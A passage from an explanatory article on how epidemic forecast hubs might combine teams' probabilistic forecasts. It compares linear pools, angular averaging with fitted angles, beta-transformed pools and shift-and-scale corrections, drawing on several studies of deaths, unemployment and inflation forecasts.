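When networks differ only by chance, their disagreement is noise from training, so it makes sense to average it away and keep the shape they share. Equal weights are also reasonable, because no network has a systematic advantage. Schulz and colleagues limit their recommendation to this situation. They say that if forecasts come from different models or data, a linear pool may represent the possible scenarios better, since it can keep several peaks.

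Hub teams fall somewhere between these cases, because some of their disagreement is noise and some isn't. The neural-network results are therefore good evidence about how a group that trains one model many times should combine the runs into a single forecast, but much weaker evidence about how the hub should combine that forecast with the other teams' forecasts.

The developer of a deep ensemble can also hold back hundreds of past cases, run every network on all of them, and decide how many networks to train. About eight networks were enough for 90% of the possible improvement. A hub, by contrast, gets one outcome a week for each place, and its teams come and go.

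### Can a hub estimate these numbers?

In theory, a fitted angle can't do worse than either plain average, because both are among the options, but Taylor and Meng note that this requires enough data to find the right angle. In their deaths study, fixing the angle at 67.5° gave a better typical improvement than fitting it separately to each series. When they tried every whole degree, the scores for states with high, medium and low death tolls all peaked between about 80° and 85°, but a hub could have learned this only in hindsight. The natural choice for someone with no preference, 45°, gave a 0.2% improvement, not much worse than the fitted angle's 0.8%. For European unemployment, the fitted angle did 0.9% worse than the pool.

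More parameters increased the risk. The beta-transformed pool, which has two parameters, was excellent for national deaths, with a WIS of 810, but its typical result across all the series was 1.4% worse than the plain pool's. Schulz and colleagues also found that the benefit of their corrections varied more when the data for fitting them were scarce. A hub could reduce this problem by fitting one angle or one scale factor to all states together, but this would ignore real differences between them.

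Those differences can be large. Throughout the deaths study, the best angle stayed close to 0° for Florida and 90° for Texas, which a forecaster could not have predicted from anything about the two states. The best angle also changed over time. For US inflation, it rose from 0° to about 50° after some early jumps, and the angles for electricity prices varied over a range of about 30°. An angle fitted in a quiet period may be wrong once a wave begins, for the same reason that trained weights failed near the peaks of COVID-19 cases.

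Some of the apparent change comes from the scale of the graph. If a third team joined the two in the example and submitted values up to 6,000 by mistake, the rescaled axis would cover about 100 times as many cases. A 45° line would then be almost flat between teams A and B, and restoring the original slope would require an angle of 89.4°. Yu and colleagues avoid this by defining angles relative to the quantiles of the linear pool, most of which change little when one team is far off.

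Wu and Griffin deal with real changes by using information available before the outcome. Their correction to a pooled forecast depends on eight features of its current shape, such as its width and the relative length of its tails. In simulations where the error switched between regimes, this version had the best logarithmic score. A hub could try using such features to set an angle, but it would again need a record of past forecasts. The method ignores the features for the first 20 periods, almost five months in a weekly hub, because there is too little history to tell whether the current shape is unusual.

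The shift and scale factor also pose a problem in an epidemic, where counts rise and fall by large factors. A shift of −33 cases is harmless when a state expects 110 cases but makes the forecast negative when it expects 20. Applying the correction to the logarithms of the forecasts would turn the shift into a percentage change, which suits such counts. Nobody in these studies tested this on hub forecasts.

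Angular and radial averaging also need a full CDF from every team, so a hub that collects quantiles has to rebuild the curves first. Taylor and Meng joined the 23 reported points with straight lines and added short ends beyond the 1% and 99% quantiles. Cutting the distributions off at those quantiles instead gave very similar scores, which suggests that the choice matters little at the levels a hub scores but provides little evidence about more extreme outcomes. A sloping line helps with small counts because it crosses a CDF at a single point even where the curve is flat or jumps, whereas flat stretches cause trouble for horizontal averaging and jumps for vertical averaging.

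The shifted and scaled average avoids the rebuilding because a hub can calculate it from the submitted quantiles. The hub can choose $a$ and $b$ to minimize past WIS, and the quantiles stay in order as long as $b$ isn't negative.
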